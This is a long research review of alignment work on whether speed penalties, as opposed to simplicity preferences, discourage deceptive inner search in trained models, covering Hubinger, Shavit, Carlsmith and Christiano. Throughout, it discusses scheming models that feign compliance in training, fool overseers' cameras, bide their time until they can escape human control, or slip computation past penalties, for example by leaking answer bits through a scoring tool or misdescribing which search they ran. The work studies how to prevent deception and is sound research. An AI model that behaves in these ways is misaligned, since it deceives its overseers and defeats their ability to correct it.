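Hutter also discusses a cruder method called SIMPLE. It gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second step of those left over, and so on. Programs far down the list get a tiny share of the steps, but one of the programs on the list is Levin search itself, so for any problem SIMPLE is slower than Levin search by at most a fixed factor. The solution SIMPLE returns may therefore be one that Levin search found inside it, using Levin search's criterion rather than SIMPLE's.

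Hutter's algorithm looks directly for the fastest program. It searches through proofs that a program solves the problem within a stated time, and runs the program with the best proven time so far. If the time bound is quick to calculate, the total running time is at most about five times that of the best such program, plus a constant for finding the proof. For a proof of only 100 bits, that constant is more than 10^32 steps, so finding the fastest solution makes sense only if the final run takes even longer. Any search inside a model is on a smaller scale, but it too makes sense only if running the solution takes much more work than finding it.

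### A time limit is not a preference for speed

A speed penalty on the whole run always limits how long the found solution can take. If a model has 10,000 steps and its search uses 9,900, the solution has to finish in 100. But this limit only excludes solutions that are too slow, and doesn't rank the rest.

Suppose an honest policy takes 40 steps and a deceptive one takes 90. Both fit within the limit of 100, so a search that accepts the first policy to pass its test will return whichever it reaches first. If the deceptive policy is easier to specify, the search may well reach it first. A limit of 50 steps would exclude it, but a lower limit helps the model only if it reduces the total computation. If the policy runs only once, the honest one saves 50 steps, and one more test might take at least that many.

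A step limit that starts low and rises comes closer to favoring fast policies. If the search allows every candidate 10 steps, then 20, then 40, the honest policy finishes before the deceptive one has enough time. Levin search raises its limits this way, but it also gives shorter programs more time. If the deceptive policy were two bits shorter, it would get four times as many steps as the honest one but need only 2.25 times as many, so it would finish first.

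A penalty on only the longest run discourages neither plotting nor slow solutions on easy tasks, because runs on those tasks can take as long as the run on the hardest input without increasing the penalty.

### Training can change the inner search

The argument so far has mostly treated the inner search as fixed, but gradient descent adjusts the parameters that control the search along with all the others. If the training loss includes a penalty for running time, training could reshape the search until the search itself favors fast solutions. This objection to Hubinger's argument also dates from 2022. The inner search's criterion indeed isn't fixed in advance, but a speed penalty favors such a change only if it lowers the model's total running time.

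Suppose a search takes 1 extra step in each of 1,000 tests to compare candidates by speed, and the winner is 25 steps faster as a result. If the model runs the winner once, it takes 975 more steps overall than it would without the comparison. It breaks even at 40 runs, and beyond that the speed penalty favors adding the comparison.

Changing which candidates the search generates may add less running time than adding a comparison to each test. Knowledge stored in the parameters needn't add any running time, so training could make the model propose faster candidates. In the search with 1,000 candidates, making each one a step faster saves 1,001 steps, even if the model runs the winner only once. This is probably the most promising way for speed pressure to affect a solution that the model uses once and discards.

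The change can still make the search longer overall if faster candidates are less likely to work. If it lowered the success rate by 2%, the search would need about 20 more candidates. At about 80 steps each, they would add about 1,600 steps, more than the change saves. Whether the change saves steps overall depends on the task and on what the model has already learned, so researchers have also measured what real searches return when searching is penalized.

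| Condition | Speed pressure is more likely to reach the found solution if | It is less likely to if |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the search | The model tests few candidates | The model tests thousands |
| Reuse | The penalty covers many runs of the winner | The model runs the winner once |
| Supply of solutions | Many candidates work, including fast ones | Working candidates are rare, or the fast ones seldom work |
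| Cost of a test | Most of it comes from running the candidate | Most of it comes from generating or scoring the candidate |
| Slow candidates | The search gives up on them early or raises its time limit gradually | The search runs each to the end or sets one generous limit |
| Outer penalty | It counts the average run | It counts only the longest run |

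## 2022 and 2023: how much of the case against deception survives

Even if a speed penalty barely affects what an inner search finds, it might discourage deception in the model that runs the search. Yonadav Shavit's *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that it would, if the penalty is strong enough relative to training's preference for short programs. Shavit developed the argument in long conversations with Hubinger, who was more skeptical of speed priors.

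A model could become deceptive because it picked up a goal early in training and later behaved well to protect that goal. Shavit sets this possibility aside and asks whether training would favor a deceptive model even if the model's history made no difference. If it wouldn't, developers could concentrate on the goals a model learns early, before it can deceive anyone.

### Three programs that do well in training

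Shavit compares three deliberately crude programs. All of them use a routine called "mesaoptimize", which tries out candidate actions and returns the one that scores best on a given objective. The programs differ in how they get the objective.

An honest program stores a way to identify a proxy for the training goal and pursues that proxy. A proxy here is an objective that matches the training goal on the training tasks. A deriving program stores only a simple goal of its own. On every run, it works out that it has to do well in training to reach that goal, and then what training rewards. A checking program stores a simple goal, a way to identify the proxy, and a test for whether it is in training. The test result determines whether it pursues the simple goal or the proxy.

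| Program | What it stores besides the shared parts | Extra work on each run | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A routine for identifying the proxy | Runs the routine | Middle | Shortest |
| Deriving | A simple goal and some code for planning beyond the current task | Works out that it should comply, and how | Shortest, if the honest program's routine is long | Probably longest |
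| Checking | The routine, a simple goal and the test | Runs the test and the routine | Longest | Slightly longer than honest |

The honest program beats the checking program on both length and time, though only narrowly. Its contest with the deriving program depends on how training weighs the two. Suppose training treats one bit of length as equal to g steps of running time. The honest program's routine is s bits long, and the deriving program's goal and planning code take a bits. Rediscovering what training rewards takes F steps, and reasoning about the world beyond the task takes W. Everything else is the same for both programs and cancels out, so the honest program has the lower total cost if

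g · s < g · a + F + W.

Since a and W can't be negative, the honest program is sure to win if g · s < F. In words, storing a fact must cost less than rediscovering it. (The inequality printed in the post points the other way, but Shavit's explanation makes the intended direction clear.)

For example, suppose the routine takes 300 bits, the goal and planning code take 50, rediscovery takes 20,000 steps and the wider reasoning takes 5,000. At 50 steps per bit, storing the routine counts as 15,000 steps, fewer than rediscovery takes, so the honest program has the lower penalty. With all the terms included, its penalty stays lower until the rate reaches 100 steps per bit, where its 250 extra bits count as much as the deriving program's 25,000 extra steps.

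Shavit suspected that storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it by search, because search means considering several wrong candidates. He pointed to chess programs, where matching a few years of human improvements to the search takes an exponential increase in computing power. This shows that stored knowledge can save a great deal of time, but not how many bits the knowledge takes, so it gives no value for g.

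### The form of the penalty

The example assumes a penalty proportional to the number of steps, but the speed prior in its simplest form penalizes the logarithm of running time. If the honest program takes 1,000,000 steps, the deriving program takes 1,025,000, which adds only about 0.04 bits to its penalty. Its code is 250 bits shorter, so the prior favors it. Shavit's argument therefore requires a much harsher penalty on time than that of the prior the post is named after, at least when deception adds only a small fraction to a long run.

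Shavit proposes a harsher limit. The network runs repeatedly on its own output, starting with a few passes per action, and the trainers allow another pass only if the network can't yet do the task well. If each pass provides 100,000 steps, the honest program needs 10 passes and the deriving program needs 11, so training reaches the honest one first. At 300,000 steps per pass, however, both programs fit into four passes, and the preference for short programs determines which one training reaches. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* raises this difficulty and expresses doubt that the method could compete with ordinary training, given the computation it would take.

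A commenter challenged the assumption that rediscovery takes much extra time. A capable model has to work out what each new environment rewards anyway, so the deriving program might need little extra time to get this knowledge. Shavit replied that an honest program could use the same shortcut, because its goal could be to find out what people want and do it. He imagined a customer-service chatbot with this goal, which sees that people want cordial service and provides it. A chatbot that wants to make paperclips has to reach the same conclusion, but only after working out that it can't make many paperclips now and that pleasing its overseers might let it make more later.

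The commenter conceded that the deceptive program would be slower or longer. In the earlier example, suppose neither program stores the routine and the honest goal is only 10 bits longer than the deriving program's goal and planning code. The honest program then wins at exchange rates of up to 500 steps per bit, instead of 100. A penalty proportional to steps is therefore a good defense against deception, but under the logarithmic prior even 10 bits outweigh the extra reasoning.

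### If each search could find a faster one

Nested search could also break the condition. Shavit considered an outer learner that finds a search, which finds a faster search, and so on. If every level reduced the computation needed for rediscovery, there would always be some depth at which rediscovery took less computation than storage, and the comparison would have no fixed answer.

In practice each level also takes time to set up. Suppose that every additional level halves the 20,000 steps of rediscovery but takes 4,000 steps to create. With k additional levels, the total is

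4,000k + 20,000 / 2^k.

This gives 14,000 steps for one level, 13,000 for two and 14,500 for three, so nesting beyond two levels doesn't help. But two levels can be enough to change which program wins. At 80 steps per bit, the honest program's 250 extra bits count as much as 20,000 steps. The deriving program takes 25,000 extra steps without nesting, so it loses, but only 18,000 with two levels, so it wins.

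Shavit first replied by asking why a deeper search would find a much better strategy than the outer learner could have found with a little more effort. This reply is strong for knowledge that stays the same from run to run, such as how to recognize what people want, because the outer learner can discover it once and store it. It is weaker for knowledge that depends on the current input, because the outer learner has finished its work before that input arrives.

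He also asked how a search could identify a more efficient search within a single run and hand the work over to it. The model doesn't have to work this out during the run, because training can build in the handover, just as it can produce a model that always fits a classifier to the labelled photographs it receives. Gradient descent can favour this behaviour as long as models that have it do better over many runs.

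Shavit's main reason for skepticism was that he couldn't think of an example in nature or human development, though he acknowledged that AI was the first real attempt at searching for programs that search for programs. There is arguably a partial example, since evolution produced people, people wrote learning algorithms, and those algorithms have produced models that learn during a run. This doesn't show that rediscovery keeps taking less computation indefinitely, and these levels took far longer than a single run of a model, but it makes the lack of examples less persuasive.

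Shavit added that the reduction has to continue forever to keep the exchange rate from settling. If it stops at some depth, the rate is fixed again, though possibly much lower. The honest program still needs storage to be penalized less at that lower rate, so the argument needs more than a proof that the process stops.

### The routine that all three programs share

Another commenter objected that the "mesaoptimize" routine is already a mesa-optimizer, which training has to learn like everything else. The comparison assumes that a model contains a general-purpose optimizer that training can give one goal or another, but nobody knew how to get gradient descent to produce one. The commenter didn't think that dividing a mesa-optimizer into extra code plus another mesa-optimizer explained much.

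Shavit answered that the parts don't have to be separable. Any mesa-optimizer needs some minimum amount of space, and the comparison applies to whatever has that size. He also thought his case would be stronger if goals were large collections of rules of thumb, since storing a second collection would take more space. He didn't expect a trained model to look anything like his three programs, which he used only to identify trends.

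This answers part of the objection. If task-specific habits and goals develop together, the honest program may well be better at the task for the same amount of machinery. Carlsmith makes a similar argument with two people who stack bricks in the desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to make paperclips. He would bet that the first stacks better, but he calls the argument speculative for AI and gives it little weight. Also, if the shared routine differs between programs, it no longer cancels out of the comparison, so Shavit's inequality can't be used to tell which program wins.

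The same commenter gave an example that the argument doesn't cover. A model that learned to keep diamonds safe might discover that its trainers judge it using cameras, and fool the cameras when it gets the chance. Shavit agreed that a speed penalty wouldn't prevent this, because the model isn't secretly pursuing some other goal. Even his "honest" program can fail in new situations where the proxy it learned no longer matches what people want.

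### Programs that act and programs that find programs

In Shavit's programs, the search returns an action and nothing runs afterwards, whereas in Hubinger's minimal-circuit argument it returns a policy, which may do further reasoning. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* treats "mesaoptimize" as one attempt to model an inner search over algorithms, but the routine Shavit wrote only compares actions.

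In Shavit's case, the outer learner compares the honest and deceptive programs directly, using its own exchange rate between length and time. In Hubinger's case, the programs are candidates inside a model, and the model's search compares them by whatever criterion it has. The outer learner's rate might be 50 steps per bit, which favors the honest program, while the inner search's rate is 500 steps per bit. At the inner search's rate, the deriving program's 250-bit saving is worth 125,000 steps, more than the 25,000 extra steps it takes to run.

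This choice would barely change the speed penalty on the model as a whole. If the search tests 1,000 candidates for about a million steps each, it takes roughly a billion steps, and a deriving program that runs once in testing and once for real adds 50,000, or 0.005%. So even if Shavit is right about models that choose actions, the fast searches that Hubinger expected to return simple solutions could still return deceptive ones.

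Colognese acknowledged that the fastest program might be deceptive if it ran a search that favored deceptive models and didn't consider a diverse enough range of candidates. He thought this unlikely. He hoped that in a diverse enough range, every misbehaving program would have an honest counterpart that did the same useful work and did nothing where the other misbehaved.

But a search that accepts the first policy to pass its test may still reach a deceptive policy before its honest counterpart. A more diverse range of policies may even make the honest one harder to reach, if it also contains many more deceptive policies.

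Removing the plotting also creates a problem. The deriving program does well in training only because it has reasoned that it should. Without that reasoning it would pursue its simple goal and fail the task, so an honest counterpart needs something else to make it do the task, which may take more code. Colognese defines misbehavior as computation that doesn't contribute to good performance. That definition covers further plotting but not the program's reasoning that complying serves its goal, because that reasoning is what makes it perform well.

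### Memory from one episode to the next

Shavit's comparison assumes that a model starts each episode, or separate training task, with no memory of earlier ones except through changes to its weights. If the model has another form of memory, Shavit thought, its whole training is in effect one long episode, and there may be no effective speed prior left. A thought from one episode can be useful in all the others. If the model in the earlier example does its 25,000 steps of reasoning once in 1,000 episodes, that adds only 25 steps per episode. The honest program would then stay ahead only if a bit were worth less than a tenth of a step, instead of less than 100 steps.

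Shavit therefore recommended that developers avoid memory across episodes, although this would also keep a model from reusing the solutions it finds.

One commenter suggested penalizing thinking time per chess move or per predicted word, which would work even within one long episode. This would still discourage a model from plotting afresh at every move. But a penalty on the average time per move would dilute the effect of one long deliberation over a long game, and a model with memory could stay within a limit on each move by splitting the deliberation into short pieces.

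Carlsmith points out that a conclusion a deceptive model keeps in memory starts to resemble one stored in its parameters, where it would count against the simplicity of the model's goal. Whether it does count depends on the training setup, because a preference for short descriptions of the weights has no obvious effect on notes the model keeps elsewhere.

### How much weight Carlsmith gives to the extra reasoning

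Carlsmith weighed 0.1% of a model's computation against 0.0001% of its parameters. Comparing percentages makes some sense for a network of fixed size, where both parameters and steps are scarce. But the speed prior measures both speed and simplicity in bits. Running 0.1% longer adds a penalty of about 0.0014 bits, so the prior would favor a deceptive model whose goal was even one bit simpler. His comparison is evidence about scarce resources in a particular kind of network, and doesn't rank speed against simplicity in general.

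He expected a schemer to need much more extra reasoning if it also sabotaged its overseers, since it would have to keep its cover story consistent. He compared this to the game Werewolf, where villagers can reason openly about the evidence while werewolves have to imitate that reasoning while also pursuing other aims. But people often deceive each other successfully, and a model much more capable than its overseers might find deceiving them easy. A schemer can also avoid this extra reasoning by not sabotaging anything until it has a good chance to escape human control.

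Carlsmith thought speed probably outweighs simplicity here, but he didn't consider any of the arguments from the finished model's properties "highly forceful". A difference of 0.1% matters only if training optimizes hard enough to respond to it, and other influences could easily outweigh it, such as how early training stops or how much space a model has to write out its reasoning. The argument he took most seriously was that a great many goals would lead a model to scheme, though he saw this mainly as a reason to be unsure what training favors.

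Developers could try to make speed matter more by giving models less time or computation. Hubinger doubted that such models would remain competitive, and cited double descent, a pattern in which larger models first do better on new data, then worse, then better again. Models do worst when they are just large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and choosing the smallest model that fits would select a model of that size. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's reply that current models don't fit their training data perfectly. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also objects that size is a poor measure of speed, because developers can make a network shallower and wider without necessarily losing performance. Hubinger's warning therefore applies mainly to penalties on size. Shavit expected a moderate speed penalty to do little harm and to free up computation for more training.

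### Speed costs in reasoning models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning have much more room for scheming than the network in Carlsmith's estimate. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) discusses that estimate, and its author guesses that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The paper proposes an experiment in which such a model begins training with a short scheming passage at the start of its reasoning. The author gave a 75% chance that a mild penalty on length wouldn't remove the passage over a similar amount of training.

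The reasons are that training leaves plenty of slack and explores alternatives poorly. Training of this kind compares several answers to the same question, and if they all begin with the scheming passage, it can't reinforce an answer that lacks it. So a penalty can favor honest reasoning in principle and still fail to produce it.

Yet the same post lowers its estimate of the chance of scheming, from about 25% to about 15%, for the first AI systems that could make alignment research ten times faster. One reason is that the same weights produce both short and long reasoning, so a model that reasons harmlessly when it has little time may well do the same when it has plenty. Speed pressure could therefore influence long runs by shaping short ones. But that influence wouldn't extend to a separate program that the model finds or writes, because the program doesn't share the model's weights.

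A researcher objected in the comments that one OpenAI model, late in its training, reasoned at extraordinary length about what would earn reward. The author replied that the examples came from environments that encourage such behavior. Even so, the examples show that a lot of reasoning about reward can survive training when nothing penalizes it strongly enough. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* considers it likely that AI companies already penalize long outputs to save money. In a test that gave models hints along with the questions, it found that their written reasoning became more faithful under such a penalty. More faithful reasoning might make plotting easier to notice, but the test didn't measure whether the penalty removes plotting.

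*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests that speed may favor models that seek reward directly over schemers, which have to reason from a distant goal to the same behavior, and may favor simple habits over both. A commenter on the post asked whether speed is really a prior, since slowness seems to matter only if it lowers reward. The author agreed that a length penalty works through reward, but noted that a transformer's depth limits its sequential computation regardless of reward.

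Like Shavit, both posts compare the motives of models that training selects directly, not of programs those models find. Even for that comparison, *The behavioral selection model* points out that schemers can use fast habits too. If a schemer handled 99 tasks in 100 by habit and spent 200 steps reasoning about its goals on the other one, its scheming would add an average of only two steps per task.

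## 2021 and 2022: attempts to make the penalty apply at every level

Since a speed penalty on a model puts little pressure on the programs the model finds, researchers looked for a way to make the penalty apply at every level, including to those programs. Christiano suggested one in 2021. A researcher whom Hubinger mentored in the summer of 2022 tried several more and reported that almost none worked. The December 2022 review of the debate added another, along with an argument that a perfect solution might be impossible.

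### Forwarding as a fixed point

The summer project described forwarding as a fixed point, meaning an input that a function leaves unchanged. The function here turns one prior into another. Given a prior P, find the search that scores best under P among those that do the task well enough, then see which prior that search applies to its own candidates. Call the result F(P). A prior P* forwards if

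F(P*) = P*.

Such a prior would still apply however deeply searches were nested. If the winning search returned another search, it would return the one that scores best under P*, and that search would use P* too.

But a fixed point need not exist. Here is an invented case with only two searches that can do the task.

| Search | Ranks its candidates by | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Length | 400 bits | 10,000 steps |
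| Parallel | Running time | 300 bits | 50,000 steps |

The serial search runs short programs first, one at a time, and needs extra code to skip those that never stop. The parallel search runs all its candidates side by side and returns the first to finish with a working answer. An outer learner that penalizes only running time picks the serial search, which ranks programs by length, while one that penalizes only length picks the parallel search, which ranks them by speed.

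Mixing the two priors doesn't help here. Let the penalty be length plus w times running time. The serial search then has a penalty of 400 + 10,000w and the parallel search 300 + 50,000w, which are equal at w = 0.0025. Whichever search has the lower penalty ranks its candidates purely by length or purely by time, so no mixture selects a search that ranks candidates by that same mixture.

A third search could create a fixed point. If it ranks its own candidates with w = 0.0025, is 340 bits long and takes 20,000 steps, its length plus w times its steps is 390 at that value of w, compared with 425 for each of the other two. It wins, so w = 0.0025 is a fixed point. If it took 40,000 steps, its total would be 440, so it would lose and there would again be no fixed point. Whether a prior forwards therefore depends on which searches exist and on their lengths and running times, as well as on the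 prior.

The researcher had some reason to hope that a mixture of speed and simplicity priors would work. Pressure for speed partly favors simple solutions, and pressure for simplicity partly favors fast ones, so the two might balance somewhere in between. A region of priors that all lead toward the fixed point would also be enough, even if training never quite reached that point. But the balance would have to fall in the right place. If every search ranked its candidates by length, the simplicity prior would forward perfectly, and so would the problem that the speed penalty was meant to solve.

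### Why the usual theorems don't help

Many theorems guarantee fixed points, and most of the familiar ones require a continuous function. The simplest concerns functions that turn numbers between 0 and 1 into numbers between 0 and 1. If such a function is continuous, its graph has to touch the diagonal line where output equals input. A function that jumps may skip over that line and have no fixed point.

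F jumps because it depends only on the best search. In the two-search example, where the lower score wins, the parallel search wins at w = 0.0024, by 420 to 424. At w = 0.0026 the serial search wins, by 426 to 430. This small change in the outer prior switches the inner prior from pure speed to pure length. The researcher expected such jumps to be common, and so doubted that anyone could prove a fixed point exists.

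Picking a search at random, with better searches more likely, could smooth out the jumps. The average inner prior would then change gradually, and with finitely many searches some mixture would match its own average. But a match on average isn't much use, because any one model would still contain either the serial search or the parallel one. For this reason, the researcher wanted the prior to concentrate heavily on the best-scoring searches, but that brings the jumps back.

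The December review also mentioned a theorem of Alfred Tarski's that requires the function to preserve an ordering but not to be continuous. For speed, preserving an ordering could mean that more weight on running time in the outer search never leads to less weight on it in the inner search. The two-search example does the opposite, and the author didn't see how to set up a suitable ordering for models that learn.

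### A test on dovetailing searches

The summer project began with a case small enough to calculate, a family of dovetailing searches that differ only in how many programs they add to their list each round and how many steps they run each program. The ratio of these two numbers determines how a search trades program length against running time. The question was whether some outer prior would select the ratio that matches that prior.

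The length needed to specify a ratio turned out to be very uneven. A ratio of a to b takes about log₂ a + log₂ b bits, once any common factor has been cancelled. A ratio of 100 to 100 cancels to 1 to 1 and takes no bits. A ratio of 99 to 100 takes about 13 bits, although the search behaves almost identically. Under a prior that halves the weight for each bit, the 99 to 100 ratio gets about one ten-thousandth of the weight of the 1 to 1 ratio.

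The search's running time depends on where the solution is in the list of programs. If the search adds p programs per round and runs every program added so far for q steps, R rounds take about pqR²/2 steps. The table applies this formula to two possible solutions, one quick but far down the list and the other slow but near the top.

| Solution | 1 program, 1 step | 10 programs, 1 step | 1 program, 10 steps |
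|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000th on the list, takes 10 steps | 510,000 | 60,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 10th on the list, takes 1,000 steps | 510,000 | 5,000,000 | 60,000 |

To get a fast search, an outer learner should therefore choose the second setting for one task and the third for the other. Its choice depends on where the solutions are, which nobody knows in advance, and has no particular tendency to match its own prior. The researcher could write down both kinds of penalty but couldn't derive a general conclusion from them. Since only some programs solve a given task, a small change in the ratio usually has no effect, but at some values it abruptly changes which program the search returns. The available programs also differ from one level of search to the next.

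### Christiano's evaluator

Christiano's suggestion avoids these difficulties because it doesn't require the penalty to reproduce itself. He accepted Hubinger's argument as a reasonably convincing answer to the 2018 question, but asked whether the search for small circuits was the problem. If the outer search is safe and only the inner one is dangerous, developers could reward the model for running its inner search the same way they run the outer one.

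Christiano imagined a trick, called "safe search" here, in which developers divide a model into two parts and heavily penalize one of them for the computation it uses. Suppose that safe search performs as well as other methods and never produces a deceptive model. Suppose also that a model it finds has to forecast something many years away. The model fits a predictor to a small set of past cases and reports the predictor's forecast.

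A human evaluator, with help from AI, has to grade the forecast long before anyone knows the outcome. The evaluator therefore has to judge it mostly by how the model produced it, which was by using a predictor that did well on past cases. If safe search would have found a predictor that gave a different forecast, an evaluator who understood the reasons for safe search would trust that forecast more. The model therefore gets a better grade for searching safely, which Christiano called a mundane solution to an exotic problem.

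The better grade has to make up for any extra computation. For example, suppose the quick search takes 10,000 steps and the safe one takes 15,000, with a penalty of 0.01 points per thousand steps. If the evaluator gives the quick forecast 0.70 and the safe one 0.80, the safe search wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the evaluator can't tell them apart and gives both 0.70, the quick search wins by 0.60 to 0.55.

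The proposal's weakest point is probably that the evaluator has to know which search the model ran. A model that ran the quick search but described the safe one would get the highest score, 0.70. If the predictor also runs a search, the evaluator has to know about that one too. Good tools for inspecting a model's internal computation could provide this information, but they might also reveal the deception directly.

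Christiano limited his argument to cases where no single bad answer does irreversible harm. In those cases, training can correct a model whose forecasts turn out badly. A predictor that waits for one decisive chance to defect would need further precautions. Christiano also left open whether anything like a speed prior could work recursively in this way, and thought only that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't discourage people from trying.

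### Circuits that share nothing

Another idea from the summer project was to change how the penalty measures speed. Hubinger's argument relies on the fact that a minimal circuit can contain parts that aren't minimal for their own tasks. The researcher proposed allowing only tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate sends its output to just one place. The circuit can still copy its original inputs any number of times.

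If a smaller tree computes the same thing as some part of a tree, it can replace that part without affecting the rest, so every part of a minimal tree is already as small as it can be. An ordinary circuit doesn't allow this replacement, because other parts may also use the gates being removed.

The researcher sketched a proof from this. If a tree must solve several tasks, and the tasks can't share gates, it must contain a separate part for each. If any part were larger than its task required, the whole tree could be smaller. So an outer learner that picks the smallest tree would also get the smallest solution to each task, and the prior would forward.

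Complexity theorists call the underlying issue the direct-sum question: does solving many separate problems take as much work as solving each one alone? A tree of gates is a formula, an expression like (a AND b) OR c in which you must write out an intermediate result again each time you need it. Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* that the answer is yes for formula size and no for circuits.

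Dietmar Uhlig discovered the failure for circuits in 1974, and his method for two inputs shows why sharing matters. Split a function into quarters f0, f1, f2 and f3, according to its first two input bits. The obvious circuit for evaluating the function on two separate inputs has all four quarters twice, eight pieces in total. Uhlig's needs only five:

f0, f0 ⊕ f1, f1 ⊕ f2, f2 ⊕ f3, f3

Here ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1, so combining anything with itself cancels it out. The first two pieces together give f1, and the last two give f2. If one input falls in the second quarter and the other in the third, the circuit sends the first input to the first two pieces and the second input to the last two. A similar division works for every other pair. With 1,024 parts instead of four, 1,025 pieces are enough, so the second evaluation needs almost no extra circuitry apart from the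 routing. A tree can't use the method, because each piece must be able to contribute to either answer.

*Quantum Mass Production Theorems* (2022) states the full theorem, which covers every function from n bits to one bit. A circuit of about 2^n/n gates can evaluate the function on r inputs at once, where r can be 2 to any power that grows more slowly than n/log n. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) explains that the extra copies come "for free" in the sense that the hardest functions already need about that many gates for a single copy. The theorem doesn't reduce the number of gates needed for easy functions. For example, taking the AND of 100 separate pairs of bits still takes 100 gates.

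### Does the sketch hold?

The sketch is right for tasks that have separate inputs and outputs, but the combined task in Hubinger's proof has only one set of outputs, and the input determines which task the circuit faces. Let one input bit, i, select between two tasks. When i is 0 the right answer is x1 AND x2 AND x3, and when i is 1 it is x1 AND x2 AND x4. A tree with a separate part for each task is

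(NOT i AND x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (i AND x1 AND x2 AND x4),

which uses eight inputs, counting repeats. A smaller tree does the same job with six:

x1 AND x2 AND ((NOT i AND x3) OR (i AND x4)).

No part of the smaller tree solves either task by itself. The two tasks share the work on x1 and x2, even though no gate sends its output to two places. The example is harmless, but it disproves the sketch's main step, that each task must have its own part.

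A solution the circuit finds is also different from a part of the circuit. In the earlier illustration of Hubinger's argument, 9,000 gates search for a policy and another 1,000 run the result. The policy is a pattern of signals that changes from input to input. The 1,000 gates can be the smallest possible device for running policies and still receive a deceptive one.

Trees mostly increase the size of such a search, which can need far more gates. If the policy is 20 bits long and running it uses each bit five times, the tree may need a separate copy of the search for every use. That could mean 100 copies, or 900,000 gates instead of 9,000. So the restriction might prevent inner search more than it improves what inner search finds.

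It would also make much ordinary computation impractical. For example, an ordinary circuit can check whether an odd number of 1,024 bits are 1 with 3,069 gates, not counting NOT gates. A formula needs two copies of each half of the problem to combine the halves, so doubling the number of bits quadruples its size, and 1,024 bits take more than a million gates. The increase is far larger for neural networks. If a network has three layers of 1,000 units and each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the equivalent tree for one output has about a billion units.

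Nobody knows how much larger a formula must be, in general, than a circuit for the same task. According to Chukhin and colleagues, the best lower bounds for explicit functions of n bits show only that some need formulas of size about n³. Every task with a reasonably small circuit may therefore also have a formula that isn't astronomically larger. Even a formula of size n³ would be large in practice, since n³ is a billion for 1,000 bits.

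The researcher suggested letting the model reuse results when it runs but penalizing it as if it had recomputed them each time. This would save computation, though the penalty would still discourage reuse. The researcher was more worried about generalization. A model that evaluates many hypotheses and keeps the one that fits needs a larger tree for each added hypothesis, so a model with the smallest tree would probably evaluate very few.

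### A cheap tool for testing candidates

The summer project's next idea was to make the winning program's final run account for more of the total penalty. The researcher proposed giving the model a tool that runs a program on a training set chosen by the developers and returns only its average score. Computation inside the tool would incur a smaller penalty. The model couldn't use an average score to answer the actual question, so it would still have to do the final run outside the tool, at the full penalty.

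Even with the discount, the final run makes up only a small share of the penalized total. In the earlier search, each of the 1,000 candidates takes 20 steps to generate, 50 to run and 10 to score, and the final run takes 50 steps. If steps inside the tool count at 1% of the normal rate, the total falls from 80,050 steps to 20,650, and the final run's share rises from 0.06% to 0.24%. Not counting the tool's steps at all would raise that share only to 0.25%, because generating the candidates still counts in full and makes up almost all of the total.

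The discount can even weaken the pressure for speed. Without it, making every candidate one step faster saves 1,001 steps. With it, the same change saves the equivalent of 11 steps, while making each candidate one step quicker to generate still saves 1,000. The researcher recognized that when generation accounts for most of the penalty, the penalty favors whatever is easiest to generate, which closely resembles a preference for simplicity.

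Exempting the tool from the penalty would cause a different problem, because a candidate could then run its own search inside the tool without penalty. The researcher therefore proposed applying the discount again at each level, so that nested searches would always incur some penalty.

A model could also misuse the reduced penalty. To get one bit of a difficult answer, it could submit a program that works out the answer and then does well on the training set only if the first bit is 1. The score reveals the bit, and twenty such calls reveal a 20-bit answer, each at 1% of the normal penalty. Developers might notice these strange programs. Choosing the training set is a harder problem. If the task divides neatly into subtasks, developers can supply examples of each, but for most natural tasks they don't know which subtasks would help the model.

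### Making the search explicit

The summer project's last proposal was to make the search explicit. The model gets two outputs, the first of which is a switch that sets whether it answers directly or looks for a better program. If it answers directly, the second output is the answer. Otherwise, the second output is a new program, which runs on the original input and has the same choice. This continues until a program answers directly, and the penalty covers only that last program's running time.

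The penalty would strongly favor a model that made its search explicit. In the earlier example, it counts 80,050 steps for the hidden search, but for an explicit one it would count only the 50 steps of the final run. Developers could also read the programs that the model passed along, even if they couldn't understand them.

It is hard to decide what the model should see when it writes the next program. If it sees the original input, it can work out the answer while writing, when the penalty doesn't apply, and produce a program that just prints it. The last program is then very fast, but all the reasoning, including any scheming, has escaped the penalty. If the model sees nothing about the input, it has no basis for choosing one program over another.

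Some tasks can be set up so that the model can't simply write down the answer. In the photograph-labelling task, the model could see the twenty labelled examples when it writes a classifier, and only the classifier would see the new photograph. This requires the information for choosing a solution to be separate from the case to be solved, and the researcher found no general way to separate the two.

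The earlier programs also need some limit, or they could be arbitrarily long and slow. But a mild penalty might make them search fewer kinds of program, and the fast ones might be among those left out. This suggested a version of the forwarding problem in which the earlier programs would only have to keep fast solutions available rather than prefer them, and the penalty on the last program would favor the fast ones. The researcher left open whether this version is actually easier.

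### Finding where the last program starts

The December 2022 review proposed charging for the last program without asking the model to reveal it. Its author pictured the inner search as a tree. The model tries one program after another, some of which are searches that try programs of their own, until one produces an acceptable answer. If one knew when that last program started, its running time would be a simple subtraction:

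time of the last program = total time − time before it starts.

The penalty would apply to this difference. For a model that doesn't search, the last program is the whole run, so the penalty becomes an ordinary speed penalty.

The author suggested finding the starting point by pausing training and training a copy of the model on the same input with a new objective. The copy should still do the task as well as it can, but give a different answer and run for as long as possible without exceeding the original's time. Ideally, it would go through the same search, stop just before the end, and return the best answer it had found earlier.

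A copy that does this perfectly stops only one step early, so the developers have to repeat the procedure with shorter limits. For example, if a model runs for 10,000 steps and starts its last program after 9,950, the developers cut 1 step from the end, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. These cuts all fall inside the last program, so the copy keeps giving the same fallback answer. A cut of 64 steps falls inside the previous program, so the answer changes. The last program therefore takes between 32 and 64 steps, and the developers can find the exact number with five more tests.

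That makes twelve extra training runs for one input at one training step. The author agreed that this would be hopelessly slow and offered it only to show that a solution might exist in principle.

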